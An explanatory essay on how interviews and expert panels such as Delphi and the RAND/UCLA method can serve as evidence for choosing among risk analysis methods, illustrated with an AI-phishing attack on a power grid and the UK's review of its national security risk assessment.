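# Expert Elicitation as Evidence for Choosing Among Risk Analysis Methods

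## What does it mean for a risk analysis method to suit a purpose?

A risk analysis method is a repeatable procedure for identifying, describing or estimating possible harms. Engineers apply such methods to nuclear plants, ministries apply them to floods and pandemics, and AI developers have begun to apply them to their own models. IEC's *Risk management* (2019), a joint standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has entries for 42 techniques, from brainstorming to game theory.

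People who choose among risk analysis methods often rely on the judgement of experts. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and recording expert judgements. When those judgements are about methods, they are evidence for the choice. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the experts mean when they call a method suitable.

### Risk, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

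The vocabulary is less settled than one might expect. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, gave up on a single agreed definition of risk as unrealistic and list seven that their committee could accept. Most of the seven join two ideas: consequences for something that people value, and uncertainty about those consequences. The committee then keeps risk itself apart from the ways of describing it. One description is a set of triplets,

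$$(s_i, p_i, c_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $c_i$ its consequence. Another is the expected loss, which averages the consequences by their probabilities. Aven and colleagues add that the suitability of any such description depends on the situation, so the question of purpose arises before anyone has chosen a method.

Disaster researchers also break risk down by its sources. The United Nations defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, and exposure as the situation of people and assets in hazard-prone areas. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard.

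If criminals attack a power grid by using an AI model to write phishing messages that trick staff into giving up their passwords, the attack is the hazard. The substations and the households that depend on them are exposed. Shared passwords and a hospital's lack of a generator are vulnerabilities. For deliberate attacks, security analysts often reduce vulnerability to a single number. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition, which IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces, gives the common measure as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds.

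The UN site PreventionWeb, in PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, warns against plugging numbers into formulas of this kind, which he takes to illustrate what risk is made of. The product only becomes arithmetic once each term has a definition and a unit. One version that does work, from Aven and colleagues, is

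$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{exposure} \mid \text{hazard}) \times E[\text{damage} \mid \text{hazard, exposure}].$$

### The main families of method

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from a failure, such as a regional blackout, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR gates. The finished tree shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the blackout. An event tree runs forwards from a starting event through branching outcomes, usually with a yes or a no at each safeguard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that analysts typically combine these diagrams, using fault trees to work out how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

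A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that influence it. It works well when one cause affects several variables. Staff training, for example, affects both how many people fall for a phishing message and how quickly somebody reports it. When new evidence comes in, the analyst enters it in one place and recomputes the other probabilities.

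Systems-based hazard analysis allows for accidents that don't begin with a broken part. In its best-known form, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model a system as controllers, commands and feedback, then ask which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances. For example, a grid operator who follows procedure and disconnects a line because of a falsified reading has given an unsafe command, even though every component worked as designed.

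In a scenario exercise, people work through a described course of events, often in assigned roles, and record what they would do and what they would lack. The exercise produces a set of gaps and surprises, but seldom a probability. Forecasters assign probabilities to precisely worded questions with a closing date, so that anyone can score the answers afterwards.

Expert estimates provide the same kind of numbers when data are sparse and the true answer may never be known. Touzet and colleagues recommend collecting them with formal protocols such as Delphi, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They also recommend training experts in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Much of the rest of the field relies on such estimates because tree-based methods need numbers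 for their branches.

### Four purposes and one attack

A purpose is the decision or task that the analysis must serve. IEC tells analysts to identify the purpose at the planning stage, along with the decisions at stake and the type of output required. People mostly want an analysis of catastrophic risk for four purposes: finding unforeseen hazards, ranking risks, comparing safeguards, and testing whether a risk exceeds a limit.

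The power grid shows how far apart they lie. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins when a developer releases an AI model able to write highly convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. Three questions follow. Does somebody adapt the model for attacks? Do existing defences detect the new method? If they do not, do the attackers compromise critical infrastructure? The branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the grid. Put some invented numbers on it, for one year: a probability of 0.5 that somebody adapts the model, 0.2 that the defences then miss the attack, and 0.05 that the intruders then bring down the grid. The product is

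$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.005,$$

or one chance in 200.

Suppose the grid operator wants to compare safeguards. Better mail filters would halve the chance that an attack slips through, reducing the total to 0.0025. A barrier between the office network and the control network would cut the last probability from 0.05 to 0.01, reducing the total to 0.001. The barrier is 2.5 times better. Now suppose the 0.5 should have been 0.1. Every total falls to a fifth, but the barrier is still 2.5 times better because the error affects both totals equally. For this purpose the operator needs only the ratio, which a method can get right even when some of its probabilities are wrong.

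The cancellation fails if the safeguard changes what the attackers do, and Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from their failed attempts. It also stops helping once the barrier costs ten times as much as the filters, because the operator must then know how much risk the money would remove.

Checking a risk against a limit demands more accuracy than comparing safeguards does. Suppose a regulator tolerates one chance in 500 a year. The unprotected grid fails with the original numbers, which put its risk at one in 200, but passes with the corrected number, which puts it at one in 1,000. The same error did not affect the comparison of safeguards. A limit test therefore needs an absolute figure, in the units of the limit, with an honest range around it. The analyst's findings do not establish where the limit should be; UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) ties acceptable risk to social,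 economic, political and other conditions. A limit also doesn't have to be a probability. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all of them mix probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees. For the grid, a guarantee might be that no single stolen password can open the breakers at more than one substation. Whether the grid meets that guarantee is a yes-or-no question, and the event tree contributes little to answering it.

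Ranking means placing the attack in order among floods, pandemics and other threats that compete for the same budget. The UK's National Risk Register does this by sorting very different threats into broad categories of likelihood and impact on a single matrix. Consistency between teams matters more here than precision. The order stays the same if every team exaggerates by the same factor, but it can change if the cyber team is more pessimistic than the flood team.

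To find unforeseen hazards, the operator needs a list that includes new ones, and can estimate their probabilities later. The event tree above is weak at this because somebody had to think of the starting event before drawing the first branch. It might reveal a sequence that nobody had considered, but it has no place for attackers who ignore the grid's staff and switch on a hundred thousand household car chargers at the same time.

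### The parts of a suitability claim

A suitability claim is a statement that a method serves a given purpose better than named alternatives under stated conditions. Testing the claim also requires a criterion for "better". Five criteria are common: accuracy, coverage (how many of the real hazards the method identifies), reliability (how consistently different people reach the same result when they use the method on the same case), cost, and usefulness to the decision-maker.

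"Event trees are good for AI risk" sounds like such a claim and is missing most of it.

| Part | As stated | A version that somebody could test |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Event trees | An event tree that four grid engineers draw, with their own probabilities on the branches |
| Purpose | None | Choosing between two safeguards |
| Conditions | "AI risk" | AI-written phishing against one grid operator, no incident data, two days of work |
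| Alternative | None | Four comparable engineers who discuss the case without a diagram |
| Criterion | "Good" | How often the choice matches the result of simulated attacks on a test network |

No result counts against a claim that a method is suitable until the claim states what the method is for and how skilled its users are. If event trees missed the car chargers, a defender can answer that they are for comparing safeguards. A defender can also dismiss two teams' incompatible trees by saying that one team drew theirs badly. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) discuss a similar defence of quantitative risk assessment, the family of methods that estimates accident risk numerically. In *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball*, they found insufficient evidence that such assessment is in general fit for purpose. They write that its defenders distinguish poor or misused assessments from correct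 ones, but that this helps only if there are robust ways to find the flaws in an individual assessment. A claim about a method therefore has to cover the method as carried out by people of a stated skill level.

A worked example does not establish that a method suits a purpose either. The phishing tree of Touzet and colleagues shows that an analyst can draw an event tree for an AI risk, but not that the tree leads to better decisions than a method requiring less effort would.

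A method can meet one criterion and fail another. If four teams use it and all reach the same wrong number, the method is reliable but lacks validity (the degree to which its results correspond to what they are meant to describe). Touzet and colleagues argue for putting numbers on AI risk because numbers make scenarios easier to compare, show where mitigation should go first, and let analysts attach a level of confidence to an estimate. They explicitly do not claim that quantitative techniques are more accurate than others. Their claim is about usefulness, so showing that the numbers are inaccurate counts against it only if inaccurate numbers also lead to poor decisions. That may well happen, and the paper warns that people give weight to figures merely because they look precise.

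Published advice on choosing a method focuses most on conditions. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, base the choice on the dominant type of uncertainty, the data, and the decision context, including its required outputs. *Approach for selecting risk analysis methods*, an appendix to the textbook *Risk Analysis*, bases it on the expected consequences, the uncertainties, and the "frame conditions" of the work.

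For catastrophes and for AI, the most important condition is deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model or its probabilities. This is more severe than an ordinary shortage of data. An engineer who does not know the failure rate of a new transformer knows what to measure, but there is no agreed model of how attackers and defenders will both be using AI in five years, and so no agreed list of things to measure. Kutej and Rass describe a related condition, ignorance, in which analysts cannot meaningfully specify even a plausible range, and they observe that many techniques assume at least some knowledge that can be formalised. Assigning a probability of 0.05 to the last branch of an event tree, for example, assumes such knowledge.

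Analysts who accept that they face deep uncertainty often look for a safeguard that does tolerably well under many rival models rather than the best one under a single model. Kutej and Rass mention one such approach, Robust Decision Making, but leave it out of their classification because they consider it only partly aligned with everyday risk management. IEC expects its own techniques to apply best where complexity is moderate and some information is available, and it concedes that for very novel or complex issues conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful".

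### Judging a quantity and judging a method

A grid engineer can be asked how likely a phishing attack is to black out her region this year, which is a judgment about a quantity, or whether an event tree is a good way to find out, which is a judgment about a method. The two judgments require different knowledge. She may be very well calibrated on outages without ever having drawn an event tree, while a specialist in event trees may have no idea how often breakers fail. They are also tested differently. Whether blackouts occur that year gives some evidence about her probability, but her opinion of event trees could only be checked by comparing them with another method.

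The two questions are easy to confuse because the same people often answer both, sometimes in the same interview. They also overlap in one case, because asking experts for probabilities is itself a risk analysis method. A record of how well those probabilities matched outcomes is therefore evidence about that method, but not about the same experts' views on fault trees.

### Evidence for a suitability claim

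The most direct evidence that a method suits a purpose would be a track record comparing its past results with what later happened. Weather forecasters can build one in months, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose one method puts the annual chance of a national blackout at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and thirty years pass without a blackout. The probability of thirty such years is $0.999^{30} \approx 0.97$ on the lower estimate and $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ on the higher one. This record favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, although the estimates differ tenfold.

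Good analysis also makes its own accuracy harder to check, because an operator who believes a high estimate and separates the networks prevents the event that would have confirmed it. AI models change so quickly that a method's record on one generation may not apply to the next, and nobody would be left to check an estimate after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The case for a method therefore rests on its record with smaller, more common events, such as the loss of a single substation, and on an argument, usually the weaker part of the case, that it works equally well on large ones.

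In a benchmark exercise, several teams analyse the same case independently and the organisers compare the results. The spread between the teams' results directly measures reliability. The exercise can measure accuracy only when the organisers know the right answer, which they may for a laboratory fire but cannot for a war.

In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people to methods at random, give everyone the same case, and count, for example, how many hazards from a prepared list each group finds. Random assignment separates the merits of a method from the skill of the people who prefer it. But the design is flawed for studying unforeseen hazards, because someone foresaw every hazard on the prepared list.

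Mathematicians can prove a few properties of risk analysis methods. For example, they can prove that a procedure finds every minimal cut set of a given fault tree. The proof applies only to the tree as the analyst drew it, so it doesn't cover a branch the analyst forgot.

Expert judgement is available for any known method, at a small fraction of the cost of an experiment. An engineer who has led twenty hazard analyses has seen where teams get stuck and which results managers ignored, which she could not have learned from a proof or benchmark. But she has had one kind of training, worked in one industry, and rarely seen different methods applied to the same case.

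Published guidance on choosing methods already relies heavily on judgement of this sort. IEC says its decisions on technical matters express, as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion, and 44 of the 46 ISO members that voted on the 2019 standard approved it. Kutej and Rass collected about 370 candidate publications for their review, and they offer their selection procedure as a synthesis of that literature and a documentation aid. They have not validated the procedure empirically and say it still needs testing in particular domains.

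## What can interviews show about methods?

Researchers usually use semi-structured interviews to learn what experienced users know about a method. These interviews follow a fixed list of topics but let the interviewer ask follow-up questions. An engineer can describe how her teams used an event tree, where it failed, how many days it took and what her managers wanted from it. She cannot say whether it was more accurate than another method would have been, unless she used both on the same cases and later learned the right answers.

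### Running an interview study

Suppose an energy regulator wants to know whether grid operators should prepare for AI-written phishing with event trees, STPA or scenario exercises. It should interview people who differ in the method they have used, their sector and their role, because all three affect what a person could observe. For example, the analyst who draws an event tree knows how long the team argued over the branches, while the manager who receives it knows whether it changed a decision. An aviation analyst can fill in the branches from incident records that a grid operator doesn't have, so the analyst's praise of event trees may not carry over. Three methods, three sectors and three roles make 27 combinations. One of the roles should be former user of the method, since satisfied users can't explain why others stopped.

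Studies of catastrophic risk often use fewer participants. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society and business. They sought a range of seniority, institutions and technologies (AI or biotechnology), starting with contacts they trusted and finding further participants through earlier ones. This technique, called snowball sampling, helped them reach some very senior officials, but people tend to recommend others who think as they do. The study was about how governments deal with catastrophic risks rather than how analysts estimate them, but the procedure works for either subject.

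The most useful question in an interview guide about methods is about one past case, such as "What did the last event tree you worked on miss, and what did you do next?" The interviewer asks this before asking for any general opinion of event trees, because someone who has just called them excellent will tend to remember the analyses that support that opinion. An account of a single analysis also has a date, a document and colleagues who can confirm it. The interviewer then asks how many hours the work took, what decision it was for, and whether the decision changed.

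According to the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), questioners and respondents have many more chances to misunderstand each other than most people suppose, and the misunderstandings are hard to predict. For example, an insurer may take "scenario" to mean an event to run through a loss model, while an emergency planner may take it to mean a story for an exercise. Trying the interview guide on two or three people first, and asking them to put each question in their own words, exposes some of these problems with little effort.

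Researchers disagree about how much the interviewer should know beforehand. Some don't read the literature until after the interviews, to avoid taking sides. Nathan and Hyams found technical knowledge highly valuable, and when participants sent reports they had worked on, they used them to shape their questions. In a study of risk analysis methods, the equivalent is reading an engineer's event tree before interviewing her.

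Nathan and Hyams recorded interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, had them professionally transcribed and gave the speakers pseudonyms. Barons (2025), in *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders*, adds that analysts should record the reasoning behind each contribution, because contributors decide for themselves what is relevant.

The researcher then codes the interviews, labelling passages so that they can be compared. Nathan and Hyams let their labels change as they read. They put "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", and "reactiveness" under "scepticism", which became one of their four themes. This approach suits a search for themes, but researchers who want to count how many users saw a method miss a hazard need fixed definitions and two people who label the same passages separately.

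Two coders will agree on some passages by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the label as often as they actually did but ignored the passages' content. For example, two coders might read 100 passages and decide whether each one reports a missed hazard.

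| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 passages, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each says yes 30% of the time, so $p_e = 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

The coders' kappa was about 0.5, meaning that they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is moderate on a common scale. Kappa drops sharply when a label is rare. If both coders had said yes to 2 passages and no to 90, and each had alone said yes to 4 of the other 8, they would have agreed 92% of the time with a kappa of only 0.29. Reports of missed hazards may well be rare, so it makes sense to publish the counts along with the kappa. After a low score, the coders discuss the passages they disagreed on, tighten the definition and code new passages. A high score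 shows that two people read the transcripts in the same way, but not that the engineer remembered events correctly.

Interviews are good at showing that a failure happens but poor at ruling one out. Many researchers stop when several interviews in a row have produced no new code, but this is weak evidence that nothing new remains to be found. If one user in ten has seen a particular failure, three interviews in a row will all miss it with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and sixteen will all miss it with probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. If only one user in fifty has seen the failure, sixteen interviews will all miss it with probability 0.72. These figures assume a random sample, and a snowball sample can have a higher chance of missing a failure.

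Finally, the researchers send their findings to the participants and ask for corrections. This catches factual errors. An engineer who reads that three others met the same failure may also remember a case of her own. Some participants will tone down what they said once they see it in writing, so both versions are worth keeping.

### A national risk assessment and its users

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the emergency planning unit of the UK Cabinet Office, commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment. This secret assessment covered more than 130 risks, and officials use it to produce the public National Risk Register. According to *Building resilience*, the Academy's public account of the review, the department responsible for each risk wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario. Assessors then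 estimated the scenario's likelihood over the next year, scored its impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, and plotted it on a five-by-five matrix, a format that has its own flaws.

A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst version of an emergency that planners still consider plausible. It isn't a forecast. Planners use it to set a high standard for preparation, assuming that a country ready for the worst case can also manage milder and likelier ones. The UK had two such scenarios for infectious diseases in 2019, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of July 2024. In one, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and made half the population ill. In the other, which officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, a new disease killed 200 people and made 2,000 ill. Neither scenario covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

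The original version of the review, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review*, includes the Cabinet Office's questions. The Cabinet Office asked what alternatives to the reasonable worst case would add, whether to use one scenario for each risk or several, and how departments could keep scenarios consistent across malicious and accidental risks, or sudden and chronic ones. It also asked whether the assessment should show the harm before and after mitigation, what any change would mean for local planners, and how to analyse risks that trigger or worsen one another. The review also covered timescales, data and the use of outside experts. The scenario questions concern design and use, not whether the scores in earlier editions were accurate.

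The Academy first asked more than 130 stakeholders in government departments, local resilience forums (the bodies that plan for emergencies in each area) and other public organisations what they needed from the assessment and why. Some said the process was like "comparing apples and oranges". Local planners had trouble using the international and security risks, and secrecy separated the people analysing threats from the responders. Some departments were unsure what to do with the results. The Academy also identified five assumptions on which the method seemed to rest, including that preparing for the worst case covers the milder ones. It couldn't tell how far anybody had explained these to the people writing the scenarios, a problem that checking the scores would not have revealed.

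The Academy then looked for solutions in the literature, in survey responses and in structured interviews, in which everyone answered the same questions. It used interviews, expert input and desk research to produce 17 case studies of methods in use. In one, the consultancy KPMG helped an insurer estimate its exposure to a major cyberattack. KPMG used mathematical models for predictable threats, brainstorming for threats that were logical but had never happened, and an analysis of impact and response for severe threats it could not predict. In another, modellers mapped how a failure in the UK's electricity or digital networks would spread to water, rail and road. They had no data on most of the connections between networks, so they generally assumed a link wherever two assets were close together, which matters to anyone considering the method. The Academy learned from the oil company Shell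 how a business develops long-term scenarios and uses them in its strategy, but not whether Shell has made better decisions as a result.

### Why several scenarios?

The Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, mainly because different versions of an emergency can call for different capabilities. For example, if a plan for influenza assumes the disease will spread whatever anyone does, planners have no reason to build up contact tracing, which might stop a different virus.

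A single scenario can also hide how likely the whole family of similar events is. Suppose a department describes one kind of attack on the power grid and gives it a likelihood of 0.8% a year, or 4 in 500. Suppose four other kinds are equally likely and all five are independent. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.992^5 \approx 0.039,$$

or about 20 in 500. On the matrix in the 2020 National Risk Register, the single attack would fall in the band from 1 to 5 in 500, and the five together in the next band up, from 5 to 25 in 500.

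At a Royal Geographical Society roundtable held for the review in 2021, Emma Watkins of Lloyd's of London said that insurers had focused on one worst case twenty years earlier, but now look at the losses to expect at many levels of probability. She argued that using multiple scenarios keeps people from getting locked into one answer. Another concern raised at the roundtable was that scenarios can become fossilised or turn into a box-ticking exercise.

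The Royal Academy of Engineering acknowledged that good scenarios take a lot of data and expert time, and that users may assume the scenarios they are shown are the only possible futures. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. Five scenarios for each of 130 risks would mean 650 to write, score and review. Interviews are useful for learning about limits like this, since few people outside Hammond's office could have known what it had the staff to do.

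### Testing the proposals

Before settling its recommendations, the Academy again consulted the people they would affect. In one workshop, participants argued for and against "provocation statements" that the organisers presented about likelihood, scenarios, timescales and chronic risks. In another, participants worked through the steps of the national assessment as if each risk had several scenarios. A third group applied a more radical alternative to flooding, and a fourth answered questions about what the changes would mean locally.

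One stated aim of this testing was to ensure that the proposals would be an improvement. The workshops could examine only whether departments could carry out the new steps, whether local planners would understand the results, and who would object. Nobody measured whether several scenarios led to better preparation than one. The Cabinet Office could test this by giving half its planning teams one scenario for a risk and the other half four. It would then put all the teams through an exercise on a version of the risk that none had seen, and count the capabilities each team lacked.

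The Academy made 13 recommendations. Besides the range of scenarios, it wanted a study of how risks interact, a separate process for chronic risks, and less secrecy. It wanted decisions to be based on impact and preparedness rather than likelihood, which assessors often cannot estimate with confidence. The twelfth was that officials should record and evaluate any change to the method. Those records and evaluations would start to supply the evidence that the workshops could not. The thirteenth was to pilot the radical alternative, a matrix of impact against preparedness.

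### What the government adopted, and what the Inquiry found

Officials implemented many of the recommendations in the 2021/22 cycle, according to the Academy. The Inquiry welcomed the inclusion of more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases in the 2022 assessment, but found that the assessment apparently included nothing on interconnected risks. It also found that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the Academy's advice more fully.

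The Inquiry listed reliance on a single scenario first among five major flaws in the UK's approach before 2020. It called the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic a "fundamental error", because SARS and MERS had made such an outbreak foreseeable. Its third recommendation, which the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reprints, was to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and use a wider range of scenarios that represent both the different risks and the forms each can take. The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, listed planning for multiple scenarios first among its lessons for future emergencies, in a passage that East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces.

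The government replied in January 2025. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* quotes its agreement that planning should not rest "in isolation on a single reasonable worst-case scenario". The government kept the worst case but promised to refer to variations more prominently. Paul Taylor, a trustee of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the wider range of scenarios and the greater external challenge. In July 2025 the UK Government (2025) reported that it had set up expert groups to challenge the assumptions behind the assessment and published an analysis of 26 chronic risks. It planned to review the method again in late 2025 and consider how to make additional scenarios more prominent. It had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot of the preparedness approach.

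The Inquiry's findings do not prove that the Academy's interviewees were right. The pandemic exposed a gap in the old method's coverage, but the officials who left a coronavirus pandemic out of two scenarios might also have left it out of five, and the Inquiry itself warned that the choice of scenarios must be representative. The Inquiry's agreement with the Academy is not independent confirmation either, because the Inquiry had access to the Academy's report, and everyone the Academy consulted in 2021 had already lived through a year of COVID-19.

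A good scenario may also fail to prompt action. Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, says in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* that all four UK governments knew early in 2020 that up to 80% of the population would be infected in a reasonable worst case, and still failed to act with urgency.

The better evidence for listening to users comes from before the pandemic. After the swine flu outbreak of 2009 to 2010, Deirdre Hine's official review recorded concern that people might mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. His successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond in July 2019 that the method did not capture the connections between risks well enough. The Inquiry later identified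 serious weaknesses in all three areas. People who worked with the method had noticed these weaknesses without any test of its accuracy. However, the Inquiry found their warnings after the fact, and nobody has counted the complaints that were not borne out.

### Interviews that come before the model

In the Academy's review, the method existed before anyone asked about it, but analysts also interview people before choosing a method, and these conversations influence what they build. The decision analyst Simon French calls these conversations soft elicitation and the later collection of numbers hard elicitation. *From soft to hard elicitation* (French, 2022) describes how analysts first talk with the people who own the problem to learn how they see it, then build one or more models to reflect those views, and only afterwards fill the quantitative ones with data or expert judgements. French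 considers the biases in collecting numbers reasonably well understood and guarded against, but the equivalent biases in the earlier, qualitative stage have had less attention.

Barons describes that stage in more detail. A small group, perhaps the problem owner and a few advisers, explains how it sees the problem. The analyst asks about the processes, inputs, outputs and actors in the system, then about causes and effects, then about what is uncertain and whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Finally, the analyst asks what data and experts are available. The discussion can change how the group defines the problem.

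A power grid operator's answers can largely settle the choice of method before anyone asks her for a probability. If she describes an email, then a click, then an opened breaker, the analyst is more or less committed to an event tree. If she describes staff following procedure on the basis of false readings, the analyst will think of STPA, and if every answer begins with "it depends on the training", a Bayesian network looks natural. Barons notes that a lack of data, expertise or computing power may rule out some approaches, and that choosing among the remaining sound ones is a matter of judgement.

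The interviewer's background matters too. Barons observes that analysts and experts are typically trained in a single discipline and use its methods and assumptions because that is how they learned to work. An analyst who has drawn fault trees for fifteen years will interpret almost any account in terms of causes and gates. *Whose Judgement?* (2024) says that whom the analyst should listen to may also differ between a statistical analysis, a risk analysis and a decision analysis.

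Leaving somebody out at this stage can cause a model to omit something important, which better estimates of its other quantities won't fix. Burgman, Layman and French (2021) give the example of COVID-19 modellers who omitted an important feature of how care homes were managed, which may have affected decisions about the homes. One modeller said afterwards that his colleagues hadn't known how closely care homes were connected with the community, and that plenty of people could have told them if asked.

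Barons recommends showing the finished model to the problem owners and asking whether it behaves as they would expect from experience. She warns that people react quickly against models that don't match their understanding. The owners' approval is weak evidence that the model is right, because the analyst built it from what they said. Their surprise is more informative, because either the model contains a mistake or the owners have learned something, and the analyst can check which.

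## How do expert panels rate methods against purposes?

Rating panels give every expert the same list of methods and purposes, so their answers can be compared. Interviews with sixteen engineers about sixteen different projects can provide a lot of information about event trees, but they don't show whether event trees are better than scenario exercises. Panels also leave a record, which is useful because, as Kutej and Rass observe, people often choose a method implicitly or without a transparent justification.

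### The Delphi procedure

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts for the US military. Medical researchers are now its biggest users, and a 2026 panel applied it to AI risks. A panel could use the same procedure to judge methods instead of risks.

*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical Delphi panel, which starts with an open round. Suppose an energy regulator convenes twelve people to advise grid operators on AI-written phishing. Each panellist lists the methods worth considering and the jobs an operator might need them for. The organisers merge the duplicates and write closed questions, such as "How suitable is an event tree for comparing two safeguards, from 1 to 9?"

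In the first round, the panellists answer alone and explain their ratings. The organisers then send each panellist a summary with their own rating, the group's median and spread, and the panel's anonymised reasons. In the second round, the panellists confirm or revise their ratings. The organisers repeat this until the ratings stop changing, the panel reaches a consensus, or a set number of rounds is complete.

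Anonymity lets a junior analyst disagree with the person who wrote the industry's handbook, and lets that person back down without embarrassment, but it doesn't affect who is on the panel. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's creators, thought that "extreme specialists" might not make the best panellists. This applies strongly to rating methods, because someone who has only drawn event trees can't compare them with other methods. Giving extra weight to the most confident panellists doesn't solve the problem. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, research has found that it makes the results less accurate than equal weighting does.

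### Learning and conformity

Ratings usually draw closer together between rounds, sometimes because the panel has learned something. A panellist who assumed that an event tree takes an afternoon may lower her rating after reading that another company needed two weeks. But a panellist who chose 3 may also abandon that rating after seeing that eleven colleagues chose 8, even if none of them offered a new argument. Some people do this because they think the others may know something. Others change their answers just to complete the process, which Khodyakov and colleagues call forced consensus. They recommend two or three rounds for most studies, partly for this reason and partly because people drop out of longer ones. Dropouts can also make ratings appear to converge if the people who leave are the ones who disagreed.

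A simple model shows how little convergence proves. Suppose every panellist moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the group's median $m$, whatever the arguments:

$$x_i' = x_i + \lambda (m - x_i).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratings 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 become 4.5, 5.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. The range falls from 7 points to 3.5 in one round and would fall to 1.75 in another, although nobody has learned anything. The median stays at 7 throughout. If the median moves a long way between rounds, something other than this kind of conformity caused it, and the written reasons may show what.

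Organisers could test for conformity by showing half the panel only the numbers and the other half only the reasons. If the first half converges as much as the second, the reasons probably explain little of the convergence.

Some versions of Delphi, such as the policy Delphi, try to map the range of opinion rather than reach consensus. The organisers of a policy Delphi recruit people with opposing views, sometimes as many as 50. This may suit a regulator better than a consensus would, because a well-described disagreement about a method suggests what to test next.

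### A rating method from medicine

In the mid-1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a more structured procedure for deciding which patients should have which operations. Clinical trials often didn't exist, or weren't detailed enough to cover the range of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), stresses that the aim is to detect agreement among experts rather than to produce it.

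The organisers first review the research and write a list of "indications", each describing a specific type of patient. One indication in a heart study specified severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two arteries, the heart's pumping capacity, the result of a stress test and the risk of surgery. A panel, traditionally of nine people, then rates the procedure for each indication from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).

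The panellists rate the list twice. They first rate it at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. They then meet for a day or two under an experienced moderator, each with a sheet showing their own ratings and the distribution of everyone's. They discuss the items on which they differ, and then each person rates the list again. The discussion is meant to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or by two people picturing different patients.

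Panellists lose Delphi's anonymity when they meet. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control the resulting bias, for example by never asking an outlier to explain why he differs from the others. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* reports that agreement rose over the two rounds. Most ratings stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite, which could reflect either learning or conformity.

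The organisers classify each item by its median, after checking for disagreement. On a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three people chose 1 to 3 and at least three chose 7 to 9. With "suitable" in place of the medical term "appropriate", the rules are:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Suitable | Median of 7 to 9, without disagreement |
| Uncertain | Median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement |
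| Unsuitable | Median of 1 to 3, without disagreement |

### From patients to purposes

Fitch and colleagues list only medical applications, from cataract surgery to hip replacement. It is unclear whether anyone has published a panel of this kind on risk analysis methods. The procedure carries over fairly naturally, with panelists rating a method for a purpose under stated conditions instead of an operation for a patient, but some details need changing.

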